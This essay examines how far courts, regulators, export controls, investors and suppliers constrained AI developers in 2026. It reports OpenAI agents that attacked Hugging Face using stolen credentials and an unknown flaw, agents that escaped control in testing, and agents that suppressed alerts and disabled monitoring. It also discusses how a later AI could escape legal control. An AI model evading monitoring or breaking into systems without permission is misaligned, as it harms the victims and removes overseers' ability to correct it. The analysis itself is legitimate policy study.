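The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI has to obey American law. Governments can therefore restrain an AI by restraining its developer. Several governments tried this in 2026, and the results help show whether existing institutions can still constrain the developers of the strongest AI.

### Lawsuits and investigations

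California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, about four months after the attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its safety practices. Bonta is suing under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

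The state also wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted each of ten million misled users as a separate violation, the total would be $50 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might restrain the company more than a small fine would.

According to the complaint, OpenAI has already told investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 of these cases public. But a subpoena can obtain only what a company knows. Boone reports that OpenAI had found agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Agents that did this could leave investigators with incomplete records.

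The legal response was also slower than the agents. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. A lawsuit can make a company more careful next time, but it could not have stopped this attack.

OpenAI faces many other cases. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue the company. It also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and accused both of concealing ChatGPT's risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By November, at least eight states had sued over alleged harms to the chatbot's users. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports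 that Anthropic expects the investigation might force it to change how it designs its models.

None of these cases had produced a final judgment against either company by early December. The cases show that the companies still answer to courts and regulators, but it is not yet clear whether a court can make them give up something they badly want.

### Requests, licences and export controls

A government has less power over research that no law prohibits. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which protects sensitive American government networks, had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their *Joint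 statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had told the government first, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

The companies cooperated with the government more than they obeyed it. They gave it an early warning, but the government apparently depended on them to learn what their models had found.

Governments have firmer control over chips, which have to be manufactured and shipped. Chinese companies had been using American chips in data centres outside China, but since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases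 to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. But evasion limits the effect of the controls. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Senate in December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips.

China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies in October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through a website or app. Technology that is already public is exempt. A government cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, once a company has published them.

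### Anthropic's investors and suppliers

Anthropic also depends on people who could refuse to lend to it or supply it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that the company told investors, before selling shares to the public in November, that it had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. Of that, $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or rights to end the contract. An amended filing raised the total to $900.9 billion, with payments due as late as 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026.

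Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same rate. Without further growth, its commitments for the year would exceed its revenue. Revenue had grown by about 47 percent in one quarter, so the company may well be able to pay, but it has little room for a long interruption to its business.

Suppliers could cause such an interruption. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, is one of Anthropic's rivals in AI. Some other suppliers would hurt themselves by withdrawing. The chipmaker Broadcom, for example, has guaranteed $29 billion of the debt behind a company that leases Google's chips to Anthropic, so it has good reason to keep Anthropic in business.

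Anthropic may become less dependent on landlords. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company plans to set up its own data centres. This resembles an early step in the bootstrapping argument, but Anthropic would still need to buy chips and electricity and get permission to build. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, describes a poll in which 57 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community.

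Shareholders have much less control than suppliers. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board. On nearly everything else, a single share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the vote. They hold the share through a company, and they lose this control only if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

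Public shareholders can still sell, and the stock fell below its initial price within a week of its debut. A lower price makes raising money more expensive, which matters to a company with Anthropic's expenses but would matter less to one that could fund its own growth. The founders' control also depends on the law, because their share carries 50.1 percent of the vote only as long as courts and directors count it that way. Because Anthropic has used corporate law to bypass its shareholders, it has a reason to want that law to survive.

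### Models that stay inside the company

Many institutions affect an AI company through its products. Customers can stop buying them, and regulators can test them or order the company to withdraw them. A company that keeps its best model to itself avoids much of this pressure and still benefits from the model. Castro cites an Axios report in which more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI described employees' doubts about whether the companies could safely release some internal models.

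Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September 2026 and was speeding up work on the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). A company can therefore become more powerful by using an internal model before outsiders know what the model can do.

Outsiders get some information about companies' internal models. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. METR, the evaluator that investigated the July attack, also examined Anthropic's internal data. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in the period up to October 2025. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from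 the public version, saying it could help other developers. The public therefore had to rely on METR, a private organisation that could see the data only with Anthropic's permission.

Governments also rely on systems built by private companies. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 Iranian targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human made the final decision on each strike, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in one that hit a school. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

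An army that cannot replace a supplier's system has a reason not to offend the supplier. But the case does not show that Anthropic had any control over the war, since Amodei did not know how the army had used the company's model.

### Handing decisions to AI voluntarily

People might also give AI power without anyone having to seize it. This possibility caused a public dispute in November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Amodei's earlier remarks that people should turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars. They argue that if cars drive more safely than people, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths, and that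 insisting on human decisions in hospitals or disaster planning might do the same.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

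The distinction is clear for a single task but less clear for thousands. A minister who asks an AI to draft one regulation still governs. If every minister did so for every regulation, and nobody had time to check the drafts, the result would be the hollowed-out state that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Altman voiced a similar worry in July 2025, that society could come to rely on AI it doesn't understand and "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without anyone acting maliciously (Washington Times, 2025).

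Altman has since called a gradual handover to AI a "terrible idea". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. All of their companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, so their public statements are weak evidence of what they would do if human control became expensive.

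Some people in the industry dislike the idea of a handover but think they cannot prevent it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this belief a "silent consensus" in a lecture at Harvard. He said that people accept it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*). In Teslo (2026), *Handing over humanity*, an employee of a large AI company says that he doesn't prefer benevolent rule by AI but can see no other outcome. This expectation could help bring about a handover, because a company that expects everyone else to hand decisions to AI has less reason to hold back.

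Voluntary delegation would also avoid the need to change what people expect of one another, a problem that a conqueror or a new currency faces. If a parliament appointed an AI to run the tax office, the AI would hold an office that people already obeyed. It would also inherit the gaps in the office's records. Parliament could legally dismiss it, but this would become harder once nobody else knew how to do the job.

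### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI a formal office. In September 2025, its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual assistant called Diella as the minister for public procurement, the awarding of government contracts to businesses. He said this would make procurement free of corruption. Diella had previously helped citizens obtain documents from a government website.

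The appointment transferred less power than it seemed to. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human still answered for its decisions. A state agency had built Diella with Microsoft. That December, Albanian authorities placed the agency's director under house arrest while investigating suspected rigging of public tenders. Even a system that could not take a bribe would depend on the people who chose its data, wrote its instructions and decided which tenders it received.

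Formal appointments may be a poor guide to how much authority people have handed to AI. Diella has the title of minister but little independent power, while Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic without holding a formal position there.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems already function as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses, because these systems make consequential decisions with little human involvement. The paper classifies power as economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative or physical. Under this classification, Diella's authoritative power is mainly formal, while a system that screens job applicants has real economic power without an official title. The paper proposes that the four kinds of actor check one another, much as branches of government do. It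 bases this proposal on liberal democracies and leaves other political systems to separate study.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do not claim that AI systems are legal persons, but treating AI as an actor could still blur who is responsible for what it does. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face against the company's wishes, California could sue OpenAI because the law treats the agents as its products. A company would prefer to blame an independent actor. The older legal categories that the paper criticises at least identify a party able to pay.

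### AI as Normal Technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect existing institutions to remain important. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, and people change how they work to use the products, with each stage taking time. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign them around it.

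Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. An AI may be able to write a perfect bank transfer, but it can move money only if someone gives it access to an account. So people can limit its power with permissions, monitoring and law, even if they cannot limit its abilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect organisations to change more slowly than AI. They add that institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

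Several events fit this reading. Governments used old laws against new AI systems, and chip licences threatened to delay Moonshot no matter how good its researchers were. Ball, who takes superintelligence seriously, remarks that if people had been told five or ten years ago what AI can do today, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than we have now.

The July attack and the cryptographic discoveries fit less well. Both came from models that were unreleased or still in testing, so neither depended on customers adopting anything. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers without permission, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. If an AI can gain access without permission, the gap between capability and power gives less protection.

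### AI and Leviathan

Samuel Hammond, an economist, expects AI to weaken slow governments. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he argues that the costs of bargaining and checking, which Coase used to explain firms, shape institutions in general. He argues that AI lowers these costs, so private bodies can do work that once needed a state. His model for this change is Uber, whose ratings and tracking replaced much of what taxi licences had done. Within about five years, taxis' share of taxi and ride-hailing trips in New York fell from around 90 percent to 10 percent.

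Hammond extends this to courts, schools and police. He expects that by the mid-2030s, AI judges will settle many disputes privately, while tax inspectors and safety agencies will check only a small part of what they oversee. In his forecast, the federal government eventually becomes "a glorified nexus of competitive contracts". He presents this as the default outcome if governments fail to reform.

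His example also shows how a government can regain control. New York City limited the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018 and then set minimum pay for their drivers. The platforms remained subject to city regulation, although taxis did not regain their old market.

A state might also shrink because its officials believe AI can do the state's work, even if it can't. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* suggests that claims about artificial general intelligence influenced the Trump administration's cuts to federal agencies. A government that makes cuts for this reason could lose the staff who know how to do a job before any private body has learned to do it.

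| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Hammond | Events to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the pace? | How quickly organisations adopt AI | How quickly private alternatives become cheaper | Joblessness lower than some expected, but unreleased models had large effects |
| Can governments keep up? | Largely, with reforms | Slow ones fall behind | Regulators acted, but months after the attack |
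| Who oversees AI? | Courts, regulators and companies | Increasingly, private bodies | Both, including METR |
| Does control get easier? | Ordinary methods can go a long way | Yes, as models get bigger | OpenAI found more capable models harder to supervise |

Hammond's forecasts for specific periods have a mixed record. For 2024 to 2027, he predicted that weakly independent AIs would leak onto the internet and infect computers, which resembles the July attack. He also thought the largest models would be easy to control, but Boone mentions OpenAI research that found supervision getting harder. Most of his predictions about governments failing concern the 2030s. A lawsuit filed four months late could be an early sign of such failure, or it could be normal for the courts.

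Narayanan and Kapoor expect many organisations to keep AI in check. Hammond expects power in the United States to scatter among companies, cities and rich individuals, while strong states use AI to conquer failed neighbours. Neither reading describes a singleton, since even Hammond's scenario has several strong states, none of which rules all the others.

### Why later AI might not be bound

It is easier to explain why a company would obey a government than why a superintelligence would. A company has directors who live in some government's jurisdiction, property that a court can seize, and employees who can leave or talk to investigators. Bonta could sue OpenAI in San Francisco without knowing how its models worked. A court would have much less to act on if an AI had no owners or employees and ran copies of itself in several countries.

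Companies would also mostly obey the law in 2026 whether or not a later AI could escape it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will eventually become able to ignore governments. If companies would comply now with a probability of 95 percent in that case, and 100 percent otherwise, then seeing them comply should lower the estimate only to

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49.

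The numbers are invented, but any similar ones would give nearly the same answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory has a similar limit. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the theory holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI begins to improve itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that effects that start gradually may not stay gradual. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had reached a threshold it had set for AI-accelerated progress, based more on what it expected from future models than on what current models had done. A month earlier, Google had reported no significant acceleration of its own progress, so it was unclear whether a discontinuity had begun.

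The evidence of weak control is just as hard to extend into the future, because governments that made requests in 2026 could later issue orders, inspect internal models, or take over a company's data centres. These powers would be most useful while an AI depended on buildings, chips and electricity that people could reach, provided that officials knew what it was doing. In the Hugging Face case, the public learned of the attack because OpenAI announced it on July 21.
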